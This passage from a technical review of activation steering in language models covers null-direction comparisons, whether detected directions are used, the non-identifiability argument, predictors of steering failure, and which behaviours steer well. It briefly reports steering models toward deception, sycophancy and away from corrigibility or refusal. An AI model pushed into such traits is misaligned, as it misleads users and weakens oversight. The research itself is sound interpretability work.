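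*Angular Steering* (2025) steers by rotating activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. When both directions that define the plane were random, rotation had little or no effect in five of six models and an erratic effect in the sixth. When one direction was random and the other was for refusal, most models still responded, but less smoothly.

A vector with a larger effect than every null direction may still not belong to a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength at which it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. A comparison with null directions at a single strength would find one specific effect and miss the others. Hewitt used gradient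 descent to make the vectors behave this way, so they show that such directions exist in common models, but not that a mean difference is likely to be one of them.

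## Whether a direction that detects or steers is the one the model uses

A vector can outperform every null direction even if the model doesn't use it when processing ordinary text. The claim that the model uses a direction is separate from the claims that a concept can be read along it and that pushing along it changes behaviour.

A model uses a direction for a behaviour only if the concept moves the activation along that direction in ordinary text and this movement helps to produce the behaviour. A direction can detect the concept or steer the behaviour without meeting both conditions. In a constructed model, for example, an activation has two numbers, and later layers compute the answer from the first alone. If texts that show the concept differ from other texts only in the second number, a probe on that number detects the concept perfectly, but changing the number doesn't affect the answer.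 Changing the first number does affect the answer, even though a probe can't detect the concept from it.

### A readable direction that hardly moved the model's bets

People tend to take more risk after losing money on a bet that is still open, and less after the loss is settled. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) wrote matched prompts that differ in whether an outcome is still open, and used the mean difference in activations over 756 pairs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B as a direction. The direction also separated open from settled outcomes on new prompts, including 40 pairs that another model wrote.

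They then added the direction while Gemma answered 648 prompts asking for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Positive strengths push towards "settled". The table gives the average change from the unsteered answers.

| Strength | Wager (francs) | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
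| 150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every cell. Average wagers rose slightly whichever way the vector pointed. The risk preference falls steadily down the table, as expected from the human effect after losses, but only by 0.17 points in total.

The reading didn't predict behaviour either. Wagers were 84 francs higher for prompts one standard deviation further along the direction, but the gap shrank to 5 francs once the researchers controlled for prompt features such as the subject and the amount of money. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the difference in projection and the difference in wager was only 0.07.

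A further check limits the conclusions this null result supports. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario as realized or paper. Without steering, it was right 52% of the time, close to chance. Steering at a strength of 100 raised the share of "realized" labels only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The vector therefore had little effect even on a question about the distinction it came from, though some of these prompts repeated the instruction by mistake.

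The added vector may have been too small to change the bets. The direction had length 1, so a strength of 150 added a vector of length 150. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* typically added vectors of length about 18,700 to the larger Gemma 3 27B. Lengths aren't directly comparable across models, but a null result is hard to interpret without a strength at which the vector has some clear effect. The study is good evidence that a direction can detect well and still fail to steer at the strengths tested, but weaker evidence that no strength would change the bets.

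### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Steering can also have a strong effect opposite to the one intended, as a thermostat illustrates. Its sensor reads high when the room is warm, but heating the sensor with a lighter makes the room colder because the heating switches off.

Torop and colleagues found directions like this in the outputs of single attention heads. They studied Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They computed a mean-difference vector for each head and kept the vectors that separated positive from negative examples well, in most cases with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They then steered each head on its own at more than 40 strengths and discarded the strengths that damaged the output.

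In all 15 combinations of model and concept, there were some heads where adding the vector weakened the concept and subtracting it strengthened the concept. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose.

Anti-steerable inputs are exceptions to a vector's average effect, whereas here the average is reversed, so flipping the vector's sign fixes the problem. The experiment doesn't show how common heads with reversed effects are, because for each combination Torop and colleagues picked the three heads with the largest reversed effects on one set of questions and confirmed the reversals on another.

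They also looked for a way to spot these heads without generating text. They steered one head and, before the answer began, recorded how later heads that also detect the concept responded. The later heads' activations tended to move towards the concept with ordinary vectors and away from it with inverted ones. The sign of this response classified 82% of 90 vectors correctly. They treat the response as a diagnostic, not as an explanation of why the reversal happens.

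Inference-time intervention picks the attention heads that detect a concept best and pushes them all the same way. Reversing the push on heads that responded negatively improved its results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Researchers therefore can't infer which way to push a head from how well it detects the concept. These results don't show how often the reversal occurs in steering vectors for a whole layer, because those vectors reflect the combined output of many heads.

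### Steering when the answer can't be read

Nadaf looked for the opposite mismatch using function vectors for 12 word tasks in six models. Nadaf read the activations with the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. An answer counted as readable if, at any layer, it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of the words.

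In 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the answer was readable but steering could not produce it, which was the expected failure. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens failed at every layer. A small neural network trained to decode the answer succeeded in 5 of those 10, and no method found the answer in the other 5.

But the lens tested for the answer, such as "small", while the vector was built to represent the task, such as giving the opposite. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, and answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32, so the vector may have started a computation that finished only in later layers. The scoring also differed, because a steered reply usually passed if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, while the lens test covered only the next token. The experiment is good evidence that a vector need not point towards the answer it produces,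 but it doesn't show that the model holds the task itself in an unreadable form.

### Passing both tests without being used

Suppose that, in the two-number model, the activation is (0, 0) for text without the concept and (0, 2) for text with it. Later layers still use only the first number, so the answer is 0 in both cases and the concept doesn't affect it.

The direction (1, 1) nevertheless looks like a success. Its dot product is 0 with the first activation and 2 with the second, so it detects the concept perfectly. Adding it raises the answer by 1, so it also steers. It even passes the removal test of Zou and colleagues, because removing the part of (0, 2) that lies along it leaves (−1, 1), which changes the answer. The direction combines the number that carries the concept, which has no effect on the answer, with another that affects the answer but doesn't carry the concept.

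The mistake is easy to spot here because the answer never depended on the concept. Checking for that dependence would not reveal the mistake if the model did use the concept, but through some third number. Nadaf cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues on steering through "dormant pathways", which are disconnected from where the information appears to be stored. One precaution is to intervene on the network's own parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this by switching off single neurons.

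### The non-identifiability argument

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that steering vectors are not identifiable. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) also make this argument in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*.

They assume that the layers after the steered one respond smoothly to small changes, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. For a small push, the logits o on prompt x are then approximately

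$$o(x,\lambda v) \approx o(x,0) + \lambda J(x)\,v$$

where J(x), the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. If some vector u has J(x)u = 0, adding u to v leaves the approximate logits unchanged. The vectors that behave like v therefore form the class

$$[v] = \{\,v+u : J(x)\,u = 0 \text{ for every prompt } x\,\}$$

If one such u exists, the class is infinite, because every multiple of u also qualifies. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that 57 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B noticeably affect the logits.

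The three assumptions don't guarantee that such a u exists, though. They require only that some directions matter, and a model with more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its activations could respond to every direction. Directions with a very weak effect also count as having none in these figures, but a weak effect can matter when the push is large.

The most important gap is in the words "for every prompt", because a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. If 57 dimensions matter on each prompt but they are unrelated from prompt to prompt, 72 prompts are enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions in Llama, and 15 are enough in Qwen. The class would then contain only v. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that different prompts depend on largely the same dimensions, in which case more prompts would not help narrow the class to v. The conclusion depends on this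 empirical claim.

A second argument in the paper is that one could transform the activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. This is correct, and McCann's rotated copies of Pythia are a real example of something similar. But the transformed vector belongs to a network with different weights, so the argument doesn't show that two different vectors have the same effect in one fixed model.

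### Did the perturbed vectors do anything?

To test the prediction, Venkatesh and Kurapath built mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs each. They added a random perpendicular vector to each and compared the text generated with the original and altered vectors on 100 prompts, scoring it by marker words and features such as sentence length. The average standardised difference was 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Differences below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

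The perturbed vector still contains all of the original. Its cosine similarity to the original is 0.71 if the original and the added part are equally long, and higher if the added part is shorter. In the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues, null vectors with an average similarity of 0.69 to the real vector had 91% of its effect. A similar result here would show that steering still works with added noise, not that an unrelated direction can replace the original.

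In a harder test, the perpendicular parts alone reached 96% to 101% of the extracted vectors' "efficacy". But the theory predicts that a part with no effect on the logits should leave the text unchanged. The formality vector fails the null-direction test if random directions do as well.

The most likely explanation is that this figure compares final scores, not changes from the unsteered score, and that none of the vectors changed the text much. The paper describes a gap of 0.022 in Qwen's formality scores as a deviation of less than 2.5%, which implies scores of around 0.9 out of 1, leaving little room for a vector to raise them. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also expected the two versions' scores to be highly correlated if the vectors were equivalent, but with ten random perturbations per trait, the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41.

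An appendix to the latest version also counts against the proposed mechanism. On Qwen, adding the perpendicular part changed the logits about as much as steering with the original vector did. The perpendicular part therefore affected later layers, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that it wouldn't.

Another result avoids the problem of one vector containing the other. Two extraction methods produced directions with a cosine similarity of −0.54 that had equivalent effects. These directions could still share an effective part. They are 123° apart, so a direction halfway between them is about 61° from each, and up to 48% of each vector's length could lie along it. The result is informative only if both vectors clearly moved the trait away from its unsteered level, and the scores for the perpendicular parts give reason to doubt that they did.

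### Better evidence that many vectors can do the same job

Other experiments support the same general conclusion. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from different prompt formats could be almost perpendicular and still have similar average effects, although they succeeded on different questions. In a post about work from the summer of 2024, jacob g w describes finding multiple steering vectors that produce very similar behaviour. Nadaf cites a finding of more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors for one behaviour.

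Those 800 vectors are hard to reconcile with the view that all working vectors share one effective component. If vectors are exactly perpendicular, the squares of their cosine similarities to any single direction add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the average square is at most 1/800, so a typical similarity to any shared direction is at most 0.035. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector already has a typical similarity of 0.022. Either a very small shared component produces the whole effect, or later layers turn many different changes to the activations into the same behaviour.

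### When could a direction be recovered?

Venkatesh and Kurapath give four conditions, any one of which would be enough to identify a vector except for its length. In the first, several traits vary independently and combine linearly in the activations. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can separate them if their distributions aren't bell-shaped. In the second, the true vector has only a few non-zero numbers, and researchers observe its effects on many outputs.

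The third condition requires data from several settings, such as different kinds of prompt, where the accidental correlations change while the trait's signal stays the same. The fourth requires a known relationship between the vectors at successive layers, so that each layer constrains the others.

Each condition is an assumption about the model or the data. For example, there is no general reason to expect a vector for honesty to be mostly zeros, and Venkatesh and Kurapath warn that forcing most of its numbers to zero could weaken it. The third condition is the most practical because a researcher can vary the prompts deliberately, but it takes much more data.

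The proof also has limited bearing on mean differences, because it concerns vectors inferred from the model's outputs. A mean difference is computed from the activations, which determine it completely for a given set of pairs, but it remains uncertain which part of it affects the output. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (3, 5) and later layers don't use the second number. The 5 is still part of how the model processes such text, and a probe may use it, but it doesn't affect the answer.

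### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt challenges the linear representation hypothesis in another way, by testing what happens when a vector's strength changes or two vectors are added. The experiments test two principles that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a feature's direction represents more of that feature, or more confidence that it is present. The second, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two feature vectors represents both features together.

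Hewitt's vector is a counterexample to the first principle because it makes the model perform a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is to reply in a negative tone. If greater strength only intensified the same behavior, it would make those replies more negative instead of changing the task.

The two vectors whose sum steers the model towards an unrelated third task are a counterexample to the second principle. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the model would do both of the original tasks in its reply.

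A very simple network can behave this way. Suppose a later unit adds up the pushes along two vectors and switches on only when the total exceeds 1.5. If each vector contributes 1, the unit stays off when either is applied alone but switches on when both are applied, and it can then trigger a third behaviour. Several units with different thresholds along one direction could produce a different behaviour at each strength. Neural networks contain many units with thresholds, so we would expect such vectors to be possible in principle. The experiments showed that training can find them in common language models, for ordinary steering goals.

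### Are trained vectors unnatural?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are artificial. Gradient descent adjusted thousands of numbers to meet a few chosen targets, so the vectors may work by putting the network in states that ordinary text never produces. A mean difference, by contrast, is a shift between activations the model actually produces.

The reply is that nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to support this distinction. Averages of points in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and trained vectors steer better and degrade the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

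Better performance is a good reason to use trained vectors, but it doesn't show that they correspond to anything the model represents. Training a vector on the desired output rewards any route to that output, including a dormant one. A mean difference is computed without looking at how steering changes the output, so it could fail to steer as intended. That is a reason to treat its success as better evidence about the model's own representation, even where its effect is weaker. The effect is often respectable. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared mean differences with principal components and classifier weights and, by Nadaf's account, found the mean difference strong both in theory and in practice.

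How a vector was made doesn't settle whether the model uses that direction. The inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues are ordinary mean differences between real activations, yet adding them has the opposite of the intended effect. Mean differences also combine badly in some cases. When Subbiah and colleagues combined vectors for two writing preferences, each preference came through less strongly on average. The vectors interfered with each other rather than producing a third behaviour, but simple addition still failed.

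Hewitt agrees that the experiments don't rule out that some directions are truly linear. A defender of mean differences can therefore still make the narrower claim that a particular vector produces more of the behaviour as its strength rises over a stated range, and can check this for each vector. Hewitt objects to relying on linearity before anyone has checked it.

### What a testable linear representation hypothesis must specify

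By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis". Many of those they classified assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it. Lee and colleagues require a claim to specify the model, location, feature and dataset. Changing any of these can reverse the result.

| What the claim must specify | What can change the result |
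|---|---|
| Model | A result for one model need not hold for another with different training data or a different design |
| Location | The existing proofs cover only the last layer, while probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers |
| Feature | In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% |
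| Dataset | An early set of word vectors solved 75% of one collection of analogies but fewer than 30% of a larger one |

A researcher who had tried only black and white as features in the Othello model might have concluded that it represents the board non-linearly, when the mistake was in the choice of feature.

Anyone making this claim about steering must also specify a range of strengths, because Hewitt's direction would look like a normal steering vector at any one of its four strengths. They must also state whether the claim covers every input or only the average.

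A testable version of "the model has an honesty direction" could be that adding a particular vector at layer 26 of Llama 3.3 70B makes replies steadily more honest as the vector's strength increases between two stated values, on at least 90% of a fixed set of questions. One clear reversal within that range, or failure on more than 10% of the questions, would refute the claim.

To show that the model uses the direction, we need to test a further prediction. If the model uses this direction and no other at that layer, swapping the part of the activations along it between an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question should swap their honesty, while swapping the rest should leave their honesty unchanged. The misleading direction (1, 1) from the two-number model passes the first half of this test but fails the second. Copying the part of (0, 2) along it into (0, 0) changes the answer from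 0 to 1, but copying the remaining part, (−1, 1), changes the answer to −1.

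## What predicts that steering will fail

Most of the tests so far can identify a bad steering vector only after someone has run the steered model on many inputs. Predicting failure from the activations stored during extraction would take less compute. The measurements that researchers have tried also provide evidence about why steering fails, because each proposed cause should affect a different measurement.

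### Five possible causes

| Proposed cause | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs do not share a direction | Cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector | A low average |
| Positive and negative activations overlap | Gap between the two group means along the vector, relative to the spread | A small gap |
| The relation is too curved for one constant shift | Accuracy of a nonlinear probe against a linear one, or of curved against straight steering paths | A large advantage for the nonlinear probe or curved path |
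| One strength suits only some inputs | Lengths of the single activation differences | A wide spread |
| Steering pushes activations outside their normal range | Length and angle of steered activations compared with unsteered ones | Values that ordinary text rarely produces |

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) illustrates the third cause with questions about days of the week, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the activations along a fitted curve changed the answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from the model's usual ones. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses a measure called naturalness energy, which adds up how far the outputs stray from plausible ones along a steering path.

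For the last cause, *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that outputs get worse as stronger steering pushes activations further from where they usually lie. Checking this requires knowing where they usually lie, and *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) made such a check on a network that plans routes. At strength 3, the added vector was 15% as long as the activation and lengthened it by 3%. At strength 10, it was 50% as long and lengthened the activation by 16%.

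*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that activation lengths in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B have a standard deviation of only 1.7% to 8.0% of their mean. In those layers, an activation 16% longer than average would be 2 to 9 standard deviations above the mean. Even an activation of normal length may be abnormal, because it may point in a direction that ordinary text never produces.

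### Directional agreement and d′

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the single activation differences d_i and the steering vector v:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The separability index d′ uses the activations' projections on the vector. With m for the mean projection of each group and σ² for its variance,

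$$d' = \frac{\lvert m_{+}-m_{-}\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{+}^{2}+\sigma_{-}^{2}\right)}}$$

If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 1 means that a random positive activation projects higher than a random negative one 76% of the time.

Each of the three constructed datasets below has two pairs and yields the same steering vector, (3, 0). The first is the example used earlier to explain the mean difference.

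| Positive and negative activation, pair 1 | Positive and negative activation, pair 2 | Differences | Agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) and (1, 1) | (4, 3) and (2, 4) | (4, 1), (2, −1) | 0.93 | 6.0 |
| (5, 7) and (1, 1) | (4, −2) and (2, 4) | (4, 6), (2, −6) | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| (5, 2) and (1, 1) | (10, 3) and (8, 4) | (4, 1), (2, −1) | 0.93 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the positive activations project to 5 and 4 and the negative ones to 1 and 2. The means differ by 3 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so d′ is 6. In the second row, the differences are mostly in the second number, where they cancel, so agreement falls while d′ stays the same. In the third row, the pairs agree as closely as in the first row, but the second question's activations lie further to the positive side, so its negative activation projects to 8, higher than the first question's positive activation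 at 5.

Agreement is inflated when there are too few pairs, because each difference is included in the mean it is compared with. For n pairs, differences that are pure noise of equal length have an agreement of about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.22 for 20.

### Ranking 36 behaviours

Braun and colleagues introduced both measures as predictors of steering, using 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun's longer study computed agreement from 250 pairs per behaviour and tested the vectors on 500 other questions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, as did behaviours with higher d′. The rank correlations were statistically significant, but with 36 behaviours a correlation of about 0.33 is enough to reach significance.

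Agreement can be estimated from the lengths of the vectors. If all the single differences are equally long, agreement equals the length of their mean divided by the length of one difference. The length ratios given earlier were about 2 and more than 4, which implies agreement of around 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about 60° away from the steering vector.

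A table in Braun's appendix lists how closely vectors from small samples agree for each behaviour. This agreement depends on the same ratio. For the usual prompt format, it has a rank correlation of about 0.74 with steerability, but there are clear exceptions. The behaviour ranked 32nd for steerability has an agreement value of 0.90, the same as the behaviour ranked first.

Part of the link between pair agreement and average effect may come from the length of the vector. When pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel and the mean is shorter, so a strength of 1 gives a smaller push. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much this matters. Vector length is less likely to explain the anti-steerable inputs, because a shorter vector in the same direction should weaken the effect without reversing it.

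Something other than the concept can also produce high agreement. In Braun's tests, adding an encouraging instruction to the positive prompts and a discouraging one to the negative prompts raised agreement without making steering more reliable. Answer letters could have the same effect. Suppose each difference has a concept part of 1 and a letter part of 2. If the letters are balanced, the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), agreement is 0.45, and the mean, (1, 0), is the concept direction. If B is always the answer that shows the behaviour, agreement is 1 but the mean is 63° away from the concept direction. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same format and balanced labels, but comparisons across formats can be misleading.

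### The limits of one constant shift

Braun describes steering as an attempt to approximate an ideal transformation that would turn any activation for the negative behaviour into one for the positive behaviour and preserve everything else. A very flexible method could learn this transformation but might overfit a small dataset. Adding a single vector is unlikely to overfit, but it moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. It should work if the differences between paired negative and positive activations point the same way and have similar lengths.

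For every behaviour, the lengths clustered around a single peak, and their relative spread was about the same for steerable and unsteerable behaviours. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable more because the directions disagree than because the strength is poorly matched, and that difficult behaviours need nonlinear or more complex methods.

Strength may matter more for other kinds of vector. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) searched for the lowest strength at which steering with a single sparse-autoencoder feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, most features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, but 12 of 100 still missed the target at 20. Features with many similar neighbours in the autoencoder tended to need less strength, with rank correlations of −0.29 in that model and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, this kind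 of geometry helped predict whether a feature would work at all, but not how much strength it needed.

Braun's conclusion about nonlinearity goes further than the measurements support. Low agreement can come from a curved representation, but also from a mixture of several behaviours or from differences between questions that don't affect the answer. In the second constructed dataset, for example, agreement is only 0.44, but adding (3, 0) works equally well on every question if later layers ignore the second number. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that a coherent linear representation could cause both high agreement and good steering.

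Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the positive and negative activations for some behaviours whose activations overlapped along the steering vector. This doesn't show that the model has a better direction for those behaviours. A linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, and Braun tested the classifiers on the same activations they were trained on.

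### The linear accessibility score

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, from April 2026, offers a predictor that needs no steering vector. Like Nadaf's tests, it uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers. A layer's linear accessibility score is the share of prompts for which the correct next token has the highest logit in the vocabulary. For "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France". If the correct token ranks first for 30 of 100 such prompts at layer 20, that layer's score is 0.30.

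Adding a vector d to the activation should change the logits by roughly the final matrix applied to d. If the model's answers can already be read by applying this matrix to its activations, then adding the difference between two answers' activations should raise the logits of the right tokens.

Steering with a mean difference should be almost impossible for a concept whose highest score at any layer is below 0.05, and is likely to work if that score is above 0.1. The researcher then steers at the layer with the highest score, excluding the last layer, where the readings are often unreliable.

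The main test used up to 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or mammal and bird, and gave them all similar prompts. The table shows the rank correlation, across concepts, between a concept's highest score and the most that steering raised the probability of the target answer.

| Model | All concepts | Concepts scoring above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 concepts) |
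| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

The first column makes the score look more predictive than it is, because many concepts have scores and steering effects near zero. The second column shows whether the score can also rank the concepts worth trying. It ranked them well in Qwen and Llama but only moderately well in Pythia and Gemma.

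In five broader families of questions in Gemma 2 2B (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies), steering at the chosen layer had at least 99% of the effect of steering at the best layer, while steering at the middle layer had almost none. But always steering at the second-to-last layer worked just as well for three families and had 92% and 79% of the best effect for the other two. Without the rule against the last layer, the score would have picked that layer for geography, and steering would have had only 0.1% of the best effect.

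This rule suits tasks in which the answer is the next token. Nadaf's vectors for word tasks worked best at layers 2 to 8, well before the layers where the logit lens could read the answers, and Herbster and colleagues steered honesty at layer 26 of 80. A researcher who chose layers by looking for a readable answer would probably have missed these. A high score may also predict only that steering can promote a particular word, which a logit bias could do too.

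The score also has exceptions. The concept of odd and even numbers scored 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. The vector for "odd" promoted more than 13,000 other tokens more strongly than "odd" itself. Gender may be another exception, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports its steering effect as 0.012 in one place and 0.151 in another.

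### Four types of failure

To find out why some prompts failed, the same paper took five measurements of each and grouped the failures with a clustering algorithm. The shares are ranges across three of the broader families.

| Type | Share of failures | What marks it | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection on the steering vector | Treat it as a gap in the model's knowledge |
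| Looks like a success | 10–35% | All measurements match those of successful prompts | Check whether the correct token ranks second to fifth |
| High sensitivity | 10–27% | Small random pushes change the output a lot, and the activation is far from the average | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Low sensitivity and a weak projection | None; the model seems not to process the prompt as intended |

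A layer's sensitivity is the average change in the logits when its activation is pushed in a random direction by 1% of its length, divided by the length of the push. In a highly sensitive layer, the unintended parts of a steering vector could have large effects. Steering had less effect in more sensitive layers, with rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 within the five families. Much of this correlation could reflect depth, however. For arithmetic, sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, and the answers became readable over the same layers.

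The "wrong direction" type is the most common, but its share of failures varies too widely to say how common it would be on a new task. The name describes only where the activation lies. One interpretation is that the model doesn't know the answer, but a badly extracted vector could also give negative projections. The second type matters more for prediction, because up to 35% of the failures showed no warning sign in any of the five measurements.

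### Which behaviours steer well

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text, always at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
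| Characters such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Among formatting tasks, steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but can't supply the facts needed to write as Marie Curie. This is plausible, but their results are inconsistent. When they tested different steering strengths, characters and formatting reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. The ranking may therefore depend on the strength, and steering at another layer might work better for public figures.

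The precision of the target makes a larger difference. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides 72 targets into three levels of precision. For autonomy, the first level is autonomy in general, the second is autonomy expressed through self-directed choice, and the third is use of the word "self-authored". The table gives scores on a scale of 0 to 4, averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a vector trained on preferred and rejected answers.

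| Domain | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording | Exact wording, trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | 2.90 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Personality | 2.81 | 3.01 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| Sentiment | 2.62 | 2.50 | 0.03 | 1.21 |

Mean differences worked about as well for manner as for general aims, but almost never produced the exact wording. The trained vector did much better at exact wording, although it is also a single vector added to the activations. The limits of a constant shift therefore don't fully explain why the mean difference failed there, though Braun's account might suggest they do.

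These failures are compatible with the accessibility results, where vectors could promote a single word, because that word was always the next token. A word such as "hooray" has to appear at a suitable point in a longer reply, and a constant vector contains no information about when.

### Tests on new models and behaviours

Directional agreement has been tested more widely than d′. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measured it in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 26 persona datasets like Braun's, plus five on truthfulness and seven on safety from other sources. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the rank correlation between agreement and steerability was between 0.64 and 0.81, depending on the model.

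A signal-to-noise ratio did about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.79. It divides the steering vector's squared length by the total variance of the positive and negative activations, so it is similar to d′ but counts the spread in every direction. After the researchers removed average differences between layers, the correlations for the two measures were still 0.71 and 0.72. When they removed differences between datasets instead, both correlations fell to 0.56. The measures therefore help with choosing a layer, but are better at comparing datasets.

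Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. Both measures had correlations of about 0.9 with how well the mean difference recovered that direction. This supports using the measures to find bad vectors, but the artificial concept was linear by design, so the experiment can't show whether real failures come from curved representations.

These tests used new models and some new behaviours, but still only multiple-choice questions. They also measured average steerability, so the evidence linking low agreement to a high share of anti-steerable inputs still comes only from Llama 2 7B Chat.

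The evidence from free text is less encouraging. Bas and Novak found no relation between the size of the gap between their positive and negative examples and how well steering worked (rank correlation −0.12). However, they didn't divide the gap by the spread of the examples, so their result doesn't test d′. They also describe the gap as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another.

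The cut-offs for the linear accessibility score came from three small models and also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B, so a small model's scores could be used to predict steering in a larger one. But all these models were tested on the same concepts. Across the five broader families, which differ in their prompts and number of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

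None of these studies chose a cut-off on one set of behaviours and then tested it on a different set, counting how many failures it caught and how many good vectors it rejected. Such a test would need little new data, since steering results for dozens of behaviours already exist.

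## Baselines, side effects and statistics in a reliable test

A steering vector can pass all the tests described so far and still be a poor choice, because a sentence in the prompt might change the behaviour just as well and do less harm. Wehner and colleagues found 25 comparisons of representation engineering with prompting, and representation engineering had the stronger effect in 18. They warn that this count is biased, since most comparisons come from papers on representation engineering. Researchers who propose a method are likely to put more work into tuning it than into writing a good prompt.

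In 2024, researchers who had documented failures of steering called for shared benchmarks with realistic tasks, including open-ended answers, multi-turn conversations and work by AI agents. They also wanted papers to show cases where a method fails and to report how much steering damages a model's other abilities. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues also called for shared benchmarks and for thorough tests on longer text. Later studies have adopted the benchmarks, the open-ended answers and the measurement of damage. Tests in conversations or with agents are still rare, although Herbster and colleagues tried honesty steering in a multiplayer game.

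### AxBench

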